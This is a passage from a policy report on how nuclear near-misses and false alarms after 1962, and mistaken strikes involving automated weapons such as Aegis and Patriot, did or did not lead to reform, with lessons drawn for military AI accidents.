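Parts of this account remain uncertain because the crew members who described the order to use the torpedo did not witness the exchange on the tower, and Arkhipov's only public statement, in 1997, avoided the question of nuclear use. There is little doubt that the Americans were unaware of the incident. The submarine commanders left it out of the report they drafted for their superiors in December 1962, and it stayed secret until a Russian journalist wrote about it in 1995. It was widely debated only after a conference in Havana in 2002.

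The incident aboard the submarine B-59 may have been the closest the crisis came to nuclear war, but it cannot have influenced the reforms of 1963. A near-miss can lead to reform only if witnesses report it to somebody with power, and they may fear that doing so will hurt their careers. The hotline would not have helped with B-59, since neither leader knew of the danger. It would have been much more useful during Maultsby's flight, which Kennedy could have explained to Khrushchev while it was still going on.

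### A proposal that was already on the table

The Soviet Union proposed safeguards against surprise attack in 1954, and Miller dates the idea of a direct line between the American and Soviet leaders to 1958 or earlier. The public campaign began in March 1960, when Jess Gorkin, editor of the American magazine *Parade*, published an open letter calling for a telephone line to prevent accidental war. Thacher (1990), in *Crisis Communications Between Superpowers*, a US Army War College paper, describes what followed. Thousands of readers wrote letters, and Gorkin won public support from Kennedy, Richard Nixon and Khrushchev. In 1961 Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, took a similar proposal to State Department officials, and the department's director of policy planning became a strong advocate.

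Some diplomats opposed the hotline because they disliked the prospect of the president talking to the Soviet leader behind their backs. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, warned of Russian tricks. The John Birch Society, an anti-communist group, organised its own letter-writing campaign against the hotline.

*Implications of a Direct Telephone Link* (1961), a CIA memo written 18 months before the crisis, gives a more balanced view of a hotline. The analysts thought it would be most useful if a missile or bomber escaped control and headed for the other country. The side responsible could give a warning, and the other side would probably believe it, because nobody would start a war by launching a single weapon and calling to warn about it. But leaders in a crisis often want to keep their intentions vague, and a direct line would let each demand answers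 that the other did not want to give. The analysts also expected Khrushchev to use it to complain about American reconnaissance flights, and China, France and West Germany to resent it.

By the summer of 1962 the American and Soviet governments had both accepted the principle of rapid communications between heads of government. *Hot Line Agreements*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, notes that the United States included the idea in a draft disarmament treaty that April. The Soviet Union added something similar to its own draft in July, but would not separate it from the rest of its disarmament programme. An inexpensive telegraph line therefore had to wait for an agreement on general disarmament, which was not close.

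The crisis broke that link. On 12 December 1962 the United States submitted a paper to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, arguing that governments could adopt measures against accidental war one at a time. The Soviet Union accepted the direct line on 5 April 1963, surprising officials in Washington, who attributed the change to the crisis. Negotiators settled the details in only 19 sessions between 6 May and 20 June.

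The idea, the technology and the negotiating committee all existed before the crisis, and the Soviet position was what changed after it. This is good evidence that the crisis caused the reform, or at least its timing. The two governments might have agreed on a hotline eventually without the crisis, but probably not in 1963. The case also fits Kingdon's theory, since specialists had prepared the solution before the problem became urgent.

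### How the line worked

The agreement, a short *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) with a technical annex, committed each government to keep the link running on its own territory and to deliver messages promptly to its head of government.

The hotline was a pair of teleprinters, not the red telephone of popular imagination. The main cable ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with a radio link through Tangier as a backup. Moscow wrote in Russian and Washington in English, and each side translated what it received. Kennedy preferred text because he feared that a few heated words over a telephone might lead to war. The United States sold the Soviet Union encoding machines, and each government gave the code tapes for its own messages to the other's embassy in its capital. The two governments shared the cost of leasing the cable.

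The hotline opened on 30 August 1963 (Thacher gives 31 August). It transmitted 66 words per minute, so a 1,000-word letter took about 15 minutes. Operators tested it with harmless texts, and the Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that the Pentagon sent the rules of golf and Moscow replied with descriptions of seventeenth-century Russian hairstyles. A Danish bulldozer operator reportedly cut the cable in 1965, and a thief supposedly stole 20 feet of it without knowing what it was.

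The leaders first used the hotline in a crisis on 5 June 1967, the day the Six-Day War began between Israel and its Arab neighbours. According to the American president's library, in its notes on Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin's *Original hotline message* (1967), Lyndon Johnson heard at 7:57 a.m. that Kosygin wanted to contact him, and replied at 8:57. A similar exchange in 1962 might have taken most of a day. The two leaders sent each other about 20 messages over the next six days. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, Johnson used the hotline to explain that the forces he was sending to the area would only investigate. Kosygin passed this assurance on to Egypt.

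The hotline could also make matters worse. On 10 June Kosygin used it to threaten military action unless Israel stopped fighting within hours, and Johnson responded by moving the US Sixth Fleet closer to Syria. The war ended before either side went further, but Miller concludes that the line intensified the crisis at that moment, as CIA analysts had warned in 1961 that it might.

Simon and Simon (2020), in *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline*, note that leaders kept using the hotline even though ordinary diplomatic channels were as fast by the late 1960s. They argue that a private message between leaders signalled that both should set aside their usual suspicion during the crisis. That is plausible for 1967, when Kosygin became noticeably more cooperative after he started using the hotline, but the outbreak of war could explain the change just as well.

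### The test ban and the fallout protests

The Cuban missile crisis contributed less to the Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 than to the hotline. The campaign for a test ban goes back to March 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific spread far more fallout than its designers had expected. Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat fell ill, and one of the crew died. Scientists later found strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions, in milk and children's teeth. Even parents who had no opinion on nuclear strategy could understand that danger. In November 1961, women marched in dozens of American cities to demand an end to testing.

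American, British and Soviet diplomats had begun formal talks on a nuclear test ban in October 1958, four years before the crisis. Their countries stopped testing during the talks, until the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. The main obstacle was verification. Governments could detect explosions in the atmosphere from far away, but an underground test looked much like a small earthquake, and the Soviet government suspected that foreign inspectors would be spies. In August 1962 the United States and Britain offered two draft treaties, one banning all tests with inspections and one permitting underground tests without inspections. The Soviet Union rejected both. Kennedy and Khrushchev were still discussing a ban on 28 September, when Khrushchev mentioned in a letter a target date of 1 January 1963 for an agreement. Kennedy learned about the missiles in Cuba less than three weeks later.

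The crisis did have some effect. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the letters of 28 October shows that Khrushchev and Kennedy turned to disarmament on the day they settled the crisis. Khrushchev proposed continuing their discussions on banning nuclear weapons, and Kennedy replied that they should give priority to a test ban and to the problem of nuclear proliferation. Leaders rarely connect a near-miss to wider reforms so quickly or explicitly.

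But the talks then returned to the old argument about inspections. Khrushchev offered two or three a year and the Americans wanted at least seven. The deadlock ended in July 1963, when Khrushchev accepted a treaty that left out underground tests, much like the one he had turned down before the crisis. By then he had other reasons to want an agreement with Washington, including a worsening quarrel with China.

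The crisis probably made both leaders more eager to sign a test ban, while the text came from earlier talks. The protests over fallout help explain why even a partial ban was worth having, since it stopped the tests that contaminated milk. But countries kept developing new weapons, and the United States conducted most of its nuclear tests after 1963, almost all of them underground.

### A repair, or the start of arms control?

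The more sceptical reading of 1962 is that two frightened governments improved their communications and went on arming. The United States had about 25,500 nuclear warheads at the end of that year, and the Soviet Union had about 3,300. The American stockpile grew to around 31,000 by 1967. The Soviet stockpile more than quadrupled by 1972 and reached about 40,000 in 1986.

The crisis may have encouraged some of this growth. Many Soviet leaders saw the outcome as a humiliation, and the diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov reportedly told an American negotiator that the United States would never be able to do this to them again. The Soviet Union already had several missile programmes under way, so it would have built more weapons anyway. Still, a government can conclude from a near-miss that its own weakness was the real danger, much as the United States responded to Sputnik by building rockets.

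On the more hopeful reading, the first agreements made later ones possible. The Option Space, an AI governance newsletter, describes the hotline and the test ban as scaffolding for two larger agreements. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 barred additional countries from acquiring nuclear weapons and required inspections of their civilian nuclear material. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced limits on American and Soviet missile launchers and missile defences in 1972.

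Arms control talks had been fruitless for years, and the hotline was the first agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union aimed at nuclear danger. Kennedy (1963) called it "a limited but practical step forward" and hoped that broader measures would follow. Simon and Simon add that Kennedy and Khrushchev treated the withdrawal from Cuba as a test of whether they could trust each other, and that its success helped the hotline negotiations succeed.

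However, the later treaties also had other causes. Ireland had proposed an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958, and the UN General Assembly unanimously endorsed the idea in December 1961. China's first nuclear test, in 1964, made an agreement more urgent. SALT began only in 1969, once the Soviet Union had nearly caught up in long-range missiles and both sides had satellites that could count them. SALT also helped improve the hotline, since its delegations set up the group that negotiated the hotline's satellite upgrade in 1971. Schelling, who had seen the hotline as a first step, complained in 1984 that few other preparations for calming a crisis had followed it.

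The four-level scale needs a small adjustment for nuclear weapons. Level 1 covers a particular weapon or its equipment, and level 2 covers procedures and communications. Level 3 covers a whole category of military nuclear activity, such as testing or long-range missiles. Level 4 covers nuclear technology in general, including its civilian uses.

| Reform | Level | Before October 1962 | Probable effect of the crisis |
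|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline (1963) | 2 | Both governments had proposed better communications as part of larger packages | Large: the Soviet Union agreed to treat it separately |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963) | 3 | Four years of talks and a similar draft | Moderate: more willingness to compromise |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 4 | A unanimous UN resolution | Small to moderate: Kennedy made the subject a priority |
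| SALT I (1972) | 3 | No equivalent talks | Small and indirect |

*Warsaw Pact*, an article based on East European archives, links the crisis to the nuclear command arrangements that the Soviet alliance adopted in the mid-1960s, which would be another level 2 response. The article cautions that the most important documents are still in Moscow.

The effect of the crisis is therefore clearest at level 2 and harder to detect in broader reforms. This does not prove the hopeful reading wrong, because broad treaties take longer and have more causes. But anyone who cites 1962 as proof that a near-miss leads to broad rules is relying on the crisis's least certain effects.

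### Why this scare led to action

The people who negotiated the settlement had been afraid for their own lives. During the crisis, Khrushchev wrote of an abyss of nuclear war, and he or Kennedy could have died in that war. They did not have to learn about the danger from an inquiry or a newspaper. Most military accidents do not endanger the leaders who must respond to them. A minister who learns that a drone has killed civilians in another country may be horrified, but she is unlikely to feel that she nearly died herself.

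The two countries also shared the danger. Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev could make his own country safer from an accidental war without the other's help, so neither had to make a concession to get the hotline. After a mistaken strike on one side's civilians, by contrast, the government responsible and the victims' government want different things.

Finally, the solution required little of either country. They leased a cable and exchanged some teleprinters. Neither gave up a warhead or admitted an inspector, and either could ignore the line. That helps explain why the hotline came first and why it changed so little about the arsenals. Several of the five conditions for international agreement were present in 1963, including a negotiating body and a ready solution, but the most immediate result was still narrow.

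A hotline would be less useful against escalation between automated forces. Johnson took an hour to answer Kosygin in 1967, which was quick enough for a war between other countries' armies but would be far too slow to stop machines from escalating. Governments would need to agree in advance on what their automated defences may do without a human order.

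## Nuclear accidents and false alarms after 1962

Most nuclear scares after the Cuban missile crisis were smaller, which probably makes them a better guide to a military AI accident. Bombers crashed with hydrogen bombs on board, and American and Soviet warning systems gave false alarms of attack. For each event we can ask what failed, who knew, how soon the public found out, what changed, and what level the change reached on the nuclear version of the four-level scale.

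### Palomares, Thule and the end of airborne alert

During the 1960s the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American nuclear bombers, kept up to 12 armed B-52s in the air around the clock so that a surprise attack on its airfields could not destroy the whole force. This programme was called Chrome Dome. *The Perils of Chrome Dome* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2011) counts five crashes. The first three happened in the United States, two in 1961 and one in 1964, and the flights continued after each. After a wing failed in January 1961, the Air Force strengthened the B-52's structure, which was a level 1 repair.

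The fourth accident happened over Spain on 17 January 1966, when a B-52 collided with the tanker refuelling it and seven airmen died. Three hydrogen bombs fell near the village of Palomares, where the conventional explosives in two of them went off and scattered plutonium over about two square kilometres. The fourth bomb sank in the Mediterranean, and the US Navy took 80 days to recover it. Newspapers reported the accident within a day. On 25 January the US government promised to stop flying nuclear weapons over Spain, and four days later the Spanish government formally banned such flights. The American ambassador swam in front of reporters to show that the water was safe.

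Chrome Dome continued on other routes. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara wanted to cut it because missiles and early-warning radars had made it less useful, and because he could save $123 million a year. SAC and the Joint Chiefs of Staff resisted, and the two sides compromised on four bombers a day. Accounts differ on whether this happened before or after Palomares. SAC used one of the four to watch Thule Air Base in Greenland, whose radar would give early warning of a Soviet missile attack. If the base stopped transmitting, the crew could report whether the cause was an attack or a broken cable. SAC did not tell civilian officials about this assignment because it had decided they had no need to know.

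On 21 January 1968, seat cushions caught fire near a heating vent on the bomber monitoring Thule. Six of the crew survived and one died. The plane hit the sea ice about 12 kilometres from the base, and the explosives in all four bombs detonated and spread plutonium. Denmark, which governed Greenland, had a policy against nuclear weapons on its territory and was due to hold a national election two days later. According to Nukestrat's *The Airborne Alert Program Over Greenland*, the American embassy urged Washington to stress that the plane had diverted to Thule and was not on a routine flight there. This false account became the official story.

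SAC ordered the nuclear weapons off its alert aircraft the day after the Thule crash. That speed is good evidence that the crash caused the order, although the programme was already much smaller and had powerful critics. The change belongs at level 2, because SAC gave up one way of keeping its bombers ready but kept the same bombs on alert on the ground. According to Nukestrat, flights to monitor Thule continued, but without nuclear weapons and outside Greenland's airspace. Spain's ban was closer to level 3, because it applied to every American flight carrying nuclear weapons over the country.

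Investigators of the two crashes also found that the bombs' explosives were too unstable to survive a plane crash and that fire could short-circuit the safety devices. Scientists at Los Alamos had a safer explosive ready by 1979. SAC had changed its flights within a day, but the level 1 repair took more than a decade.

### The 1971 agreement on accidents

In 1961, CIA analysts saw a use for a hotline partly because an accidental nuclear explosion could look like the start of an attack. On 30 September 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war. Each promised to maintain its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and to notify the other immediately of any unexplained nuclear incident that might lead to war. They also promised to notify each other if their warning systems detected unidentified objects,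 and before launching test missiles beyond their own territory towards the other country.

The text of this agreement came out of the SALT negotiations, where diplomats were already discussing nuclear risks and upgrading the hotline. Some accounts credit Palomares, Thule and the earlier American crashes with prompting the agreement, and those accidents probably helped. The agreement is at level 2 because it covers safeguards and communications but does not limit any weapon. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) includes a 1976 follow-up in which the two governments agreed on "NUCFLASH" messages, named after the American code word for an incident that could start a nuclear war.

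### False alarms at NORAD

NORAD is the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks. Early on 9 November 1979, its computers in Colorado showed a mass Soviet launch, as did screens at Strategic Air Command headquarters and the Pentagon. Ten fighters took off, and so did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, without the president aboard. The satellites and radars that should have detected the missiles showed nothing, and officers called off the alert.

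Newspapers reported the alarm within two days and blamed a technician who had loaded a training tape by mistake. National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. Software that simulated an attack had been running in a test of NORAD's computers and somehow got into the live display. NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the failure. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Jimmy Carter that the alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". American officials replied that his complaint was inaccurate and unacceptable. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, thought the reply was insulting and worried that his colleagues were complacent about false alarms.

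Defense Secretary Harold Brown gave Carter a much more positive account. Odom (1979) forwarded it in *NORAD False Alarm* with a cover note describing the system as "vindicated". Brown wrote that officers had noticed anomalies within a minute and had conclusively identified the alarm as false in less than six. He admitted several errors but found the episode reassuring overall. He also thought the Pentagon had ruled out a repeat by forbidding staff to connect the test computer without warning everyone concerned. Documents that the National Security Archive published in 2020 are hard to reconcile with Brown's timeline, since they indicate that NORAD concluded an attack was under way eight minutes after the missiles appeared on its screens.

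Seven months later a different fault produced three more false alarms. The most serious came on 3 June 1980, when SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines and, 18 seconds later, more. Bomber crews ran to their planes and started the engines. The Pentagon traced the fault to a 46-cent chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages. To check its lines, NORAD constantly transmitted messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip changed some of the zeros to twos. NORAD's engineers managed to reproduce the error on 6 June, which sent the bomber crews to their planes again.

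Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated for the Armed Services Committee and concluded, in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, that the United States had not been close to starting a nuclear war, because trained people had caught the computer's mistake. They learned that NORAD expected two or three equipment faults of this kind a year but had kept no records of them before June 1980. By the time of their report, NORAD had changed the test message so that it no longer resembled an attack warning, and had installed a display of what it was sending to other command posts. Under most conditions, SAC's duty officers now had to compare NORAD's warnings with data straight from the sensors before alerting the bombers.

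Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO) were less reassured, writing that the alarms had "nearly caused an international crisis". GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) describes a $16 million test centre, built so that nobody would have to test software on the live system again. But the auditors had warned in 1978 that the computers were inadequate and that too many offices shared responsibility for them. GAO found that the Air Force accepted the deficient system anyway in September 1979, two months before the first big alarm. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, a summary of 1985 testimony, reports that the computers were still incompatible, a reliable power supply was still months away, and false reports had not stopped.

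All of these repairs were at level 1 or 2, though a level 3 response was possible in principle. The nuclear analyst Bruce Blair argued that plans to launch missiles before an incoming attack landed had weakened older safeguards, under which leaders waited for confirmation. Critics have since cited false alarms as a reason to take American land-based missiles off high alert. The reviews of 1980 and 1981 focused instead on the warning system and its management.

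### Two scares in the autumn of 1983

The Soviet Union had its own false alarm on 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a bunker south of Moscow when a new satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm, reasoning that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. Ground radars did not confirm the launches. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile exhaust.

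The false alarm came at a tense time, three weeks after Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner. According to The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War*, new American Pershing II missiles, due to arrive in Europe that year, could hit targets in the western Soviet Union in as little as eight minutes. Even so, Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might also have doubted the alarm. Soviet engineers corrected the warning system, and Petrov received a reprimand for neglecting his logbook. The public learned of the incident only in the 1990s, so, like the incident aboard the submarine B-59 in 1962, it could not have influenced policy at the time.

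In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Soviet intelligence was already looking for signs of a surprise attack under a programme called RYaN, which Soviet leader Yuri Andropov had intensified that spring, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland increased their readiness. Nukewatch's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets* quotes Leonard Perroots, then a senior American air force intelligence officer in Europe, recalling that Soviet aircraft had stopped flying for a week and that photographs on 9 November showed fully armed fighters on alert in East Germany. Perroots advised against raising the American alert level in response, and the exercise ended quietly.

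How dangerous this was is still disputed. American intelligence analysts concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders did not believe war was imminent. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, with access to more evidence, concluded in a 1990 report, released in 2015, that the Soviet fear had been real and that the United States might have unknowingly put relations on a hair trigger. Historians such as Simon Miles reply that Warsaw Pact records show no panic among the top leaders. Moving planes to a higher alert fits either view, since a cautious commander might do it during any large exercise by the other side.

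The effect on Ronald Reagan is also uncertain. A week after the exercise he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were paranoid about being attacked and that somebody should reassure them. In January 1984 he gave a more conciliatory speech. But in the weeks before the exercise he had watched *The Day After*, a film about nuclear war that depressed him, and received a briefing on American nuclear war plans. Some of his advisers had wanted better relations since early 1983, and much of the intelligence about Soviet fears reached him only in 1984. Able Archer may have strengthened an inclination he already had, but the evidence does not show that it changed his mind.

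In September 1987 the two governments agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres in Washington and Moscow, linked by satellite, to exchange notices of missile tests and other routine information. The centres opened the following year. The senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had been promoting the idea since before Able Archer. The centres are another level 2 reform that specialists had prepared in advance, and better relations under Mikhail Gorbachev probably did more than the 1983 war scare to bring them about.

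### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995 scientists launched a large research rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators thought it might be a missile from an American submarine, and the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who opened the briefcase from which he could authorise a nuclear strike. The rocket came down near the Norwegian island of Spitsbergen. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had passed the notice on to the radar crews.

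Yeltsin spoke publicly about the briefcase the next day. Some specialists doubt that he or his officers took the alarm very seriously. The incident still gave both countries a good reason to share warning data, and in 1998 Yeltsin and Bill Clinton agreed in principle to do so. Over New Year 2000, Russian officers sat beside Americans at a temporary centre in Colorado in case computers misread the new date and produced false alarms. That June, Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed an agreement for a permanent centre in Moscow.

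The permanent centre never opened. Officials argued over taxes and liability for accidents during construction, and relations had worsened by the time they might have settled these issues. In Kingdon's terms, the solution was ready, and the temporary centre had shown that it could work. Even if the permanent centre had opened, it would have been only a level 2 reform. An accident can therefore lead to a signed agreement without changing what anyone does, so anyone assessing the response to an AI accident would need to check what happened after an agreement was signed.

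### Do armed forces learn from near-misses?

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, searched American nuclear records for accidents and concluded in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that organisations learn from them poorly. He built on Charles Perrow's argument that serious accidents are inevitable, or "normal", in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and in which one failure quickly leads to another. Adding safety devices may not help, because they make the system more complicated. The bomber over Thule, for example, was a backup for the warning system. Sagan pointed out that if it had crashed into the radar, NORAD would have lost contact with both the base and the plane, as it might in a real attack.

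Sagan gave several reasons why people fail to learn from such events. The cause is often ambiguous, and officers who report a mistake may damage their careers. Secrecy keeps one unit from learning what happened to another. Leaders who face outside criticism also want to show that the system is safe. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, officials blamed the NORAD false alarms on a cheap chip or a person with the wrong tape, when the alarms were symptoms of deeper design problems.

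In the 1980s, a group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin had reached more hopeful conclusions. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants, which did dangerous work every day with very few serious accidents. In these "high-reliability organisations", leaders gave safety a high priority, staff trained constantly and checked each other's work, and even junior staff could stop an operation that looked unsafe. La Porte later complained that Sagan had credited the group with a claim it had never made, that good management could prevent every accident. Nuclear history also offers strong evidence for the optimists, since no false alarm has led to a nuclear launch and no nuclear weapon has accidentally exploded with a nuclear yield.

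The hopeful account fits the people on duty quite well. In 1979 and 1980, American officers compared NORAD's displays with independent sensors and found within minutes that they disagreed. Petrov did much the same with a system he had good reason to distrust. NORAD also learned something between its two episodes, since no fighters took off in June 1980.

Sagan's argument fits better with what the institutions did afterwards. SAC kept flying hydrogen bombs after four crashes, and the Air Force accepted a warning system after auditors had told it the system was inadequate. Brown announced that the Pentagon had eliminated one fault, and another appeared shortly afterwards. After the June alarms he was more careful and told Carter to expect further malfunctions, but he still relied on "human safeguards" to contain them.

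Good operators may make a near-miss less useful as a warning. When they catch an error, their superiors can say the system worked, as Brown did in 1979 and the nuclear industry did after Three Mile Island.

### Why some practices ended

| Event | What failed | Who knew at first | When the public knew | Main change | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palomares, 1966 | Mid-air refuelling | Both governments and local people | Within a day | Spain banned nuclear-armed American flights | 3, in one country |
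| Thule, 1968 | Fire on a bomber | Both governments | Within days | SAC removed nuclear weapons from airborne alert | 2 |
| NORAD, 1979 | Test data in the live system | Military commands | Two days | Separate test centre | 1 and 2 |
| NORAD, 1980 | Chip and message format | Military commands and the White House | Within weeks, for two of the three alarms | New message checks and alert procedures | 1 and 2 |
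| Petrov, 1983 | Satellite detection | Soviet officers | 1990s | Corrections to the warning system | 1 |
| Able Archer, 1983 | Each side's reading of the other | Intelligence officers | Late 1980s | Perhaps a more conciliatory Reagan | Unclear |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Delivery of a launch notice | Russian leaders and officers | Next day | Joint warning centre that never opened | 2, on paper only |

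The number of deaths does not explain this pattern. Seven airmen died at Palomares and one at Thule, but the Thule crash ended the programme. Publicity was not enough either, since newspapers also covered the NORAD alarms, and those led only to repairs.

The need for foreign governments' consent seems to have mattered more. SAC needed permission to fly over Spain and had to consider Denmark's anti-nuclear policy, and plutonium on farmland and sea ice was hard to deny. The three earlier crashes on American soil gave no one outside the United States a reason to object. Brezhnev objected in 1979, but he was an adversary with no say over how NORAD ran its computers, and American officials could dismiss his letter as propaganda.

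SAC also had a substitute for airborne alert, since it could keep bombers ready on runways and missiles had taken over much of their job. McNamara had wanted to shrink the programme for reasons unrelated to crashes. The warning system had no comparable substitute, and without it American leaders might not have known about an attack until the first explosions. Only two crashes happened abroad, and missiles became more numerous between the earlier crashes and the later ones, so nobody can say how much each condition contributed.

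If the same conditions apply to AI, armed forces will be most willing to give up uses that an ally can veto and older methods can replace. Patrols by autonomous drones from a base in another country might be an example. Targeting software that has become part of every headquarters looks more like NORAD's computers, and armed forces would probably respond to a lethal error by improving the checks and updating the software.

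### Near-misses missing from the record

Historians learn of near-misses through wreckage, newspaper leaks and documents that governments later release, so the well-known cases are not a random sample. The public did not learn of an alarm on 28 May 1980 until 2012. Accounts of famous cases can also change as more records appear. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was reportedly a minute from waking the president when he learned that the attack warning was false. The National Security Archive dated this to November 1979, but the Arms Control Association revised its account in 2020 after further releases and dates it to June 1980.

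The missing cases could bias the comparison in either direction. Reforms leave committee reports and treaties, so a scare that changed policy is easier to find than one that everybody ignored. This makes near-misses look more influential than they were. But engineers may have fixed hundreds of small faults without anyone calling them near-misses, in which case narrow responses are even more common than they appear in the table. Soviet records are also much thinner than American ones.

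Hart and Goldwater provide rare figures on how often possible attacks were assessed. From the start of 1979 to the end of June 1980, American command posts held 147 conferences to assess possible threats to North America, and more than 3,700 routine ones about other sensor readings or changes to equipment. Four alarms went on to the next stage, which brought in more senior officers. Almost everything written about the period concerns two of them. Of the other two, one came from a radar in Oregon that misidentified a falling rocket body as a missile, and the other from a Soviet training launch with an unusual trajectory.

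The same problem will affect evidence about military AI. A strike on the wrong building may become public because people die, whereas a wrong recommendation that an analyst rejects may be recorded only in a classified log. Researchers could not work out how often such errors lead to reform unless armed forces also recorded the harmless ones. NORAD was not doing this for its equipment faults before June 1980.

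## Accidents with automated weapons and mistaken strikes before 2026

The closest precedents for a military AI accident are three American cases between 1988 and 2017. In each, a crew misread an automated system or trusted it too much.

### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. An Iran Air Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used, and headed towards the ship. Seven minutes later the *Vincennes* shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

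The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracked many aircraft at once and automated much of the work of matching weapons to targets. Aegis also recorded its data, so investigators could compare the recordings with the crew's memories. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, published as the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The recordings showed Flight 655 climbing steadily inside its assigned corridor and transmitting a civilian code, but the crew had believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them.

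The crew's belief that the airliner was an F-14 began just after take-off, when the sailor responsible for identification selected the plane on his display and received a military code that the crew associated with F-14s. An operator had to move his equipment's listening area by hand, and it stayed around the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. The code may well have come from a military plane on the ground.

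Shortly before the launch, another sailor began reporting that the aircraft was descending, although his own display would have shown it climbing. The officer advising the captain on air defence passed this on without checking the readout in front of him. The large screens the senior officers watched could not show altitude. The captain, Will Rogers, was also dealing with the gunboats and a jammed gun, and had less than a minute to decide whether to fire.

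Fogarty therefore had accurate tapes that contradicted witnesses' sincere memories. He asked for a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, and used their advice to suggest "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously distort new information to fit it. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis had "performed as designed" and that people still had to identify the type of aircraft. Crowe held Iran mainly responsible for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight.

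The Navy had a stake in this conclusion. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that senior officers had feared for weeks that the inquiry would discredit Aegis. The crew's mistaken belief had shaped the first official account. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* noted that Crowe had told the public that the plane was diving and outside its normal corridor.

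Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens, a way to make the listening area follow the selected aircraft, and more training for crowded civilian airspace. Crowe wanted further work on how well the displays suited their users. These are level 1 and 2 reforms, and they suggest the design contributed more than the phrase "performed as designed" implies. Fogarty recommended no discipline and no change to the rules on when ships could fire. The regional commander issued a mild letter of censure to the air defense officer, but the defense secretary had it withdrawn.

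*Machine Failing* (Ding 2024), a study in the Texas National Security Review, traces the display problem to the 1970s. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the manufacturer RCA who had served on ships with earlier systems, argued fiercely for an indicator of whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. He lost the argument, so sailors had to compare altitude readings taken at different times and do the subtraction themselves during a battle.

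Ding also cites a later reconstruction in which Aegis gave the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to an American plane landing on a carrier. Crew members who asked about the old number would have been told, accurately, that the American plane was descending, and would have thought this was the airliner. This explanation remains uncertain because Fogarty had found no confusion between tracks.

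### The Patriot shootdowns

Operators of the Army's Patriot air defence system faced many of the same difficulties as the crew of the *Vincennes*. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) reviewed two decades of Army reports on how people worked with the system and found no mention of the *Vincennes*. Specialists had discussed the case widely, but its lessons apparently did not pass from the Navy to the Army.

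In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot air defense system was used mainly to stop ballistic missiles, but it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. On 23 March, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the battery but hurt nobody. About a week after that, Patriot classified an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and a battery fired on it, killing the pilot.

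Hawley counts 11 engagements, two of them against friendly aircraft. Ding also includes the F-16 incident, which makes three of 12. Hawley says those who fired on the Tornado had less than ten seconds to decide, but a British inquiry said they had about a minute.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success but identified three weaknesses behind the friendly-fire incidents. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Patriot batteries also received too little information from other radars and aircraft. Finally, Patriot worked largely automatically, and its operators had learned to trust the software.

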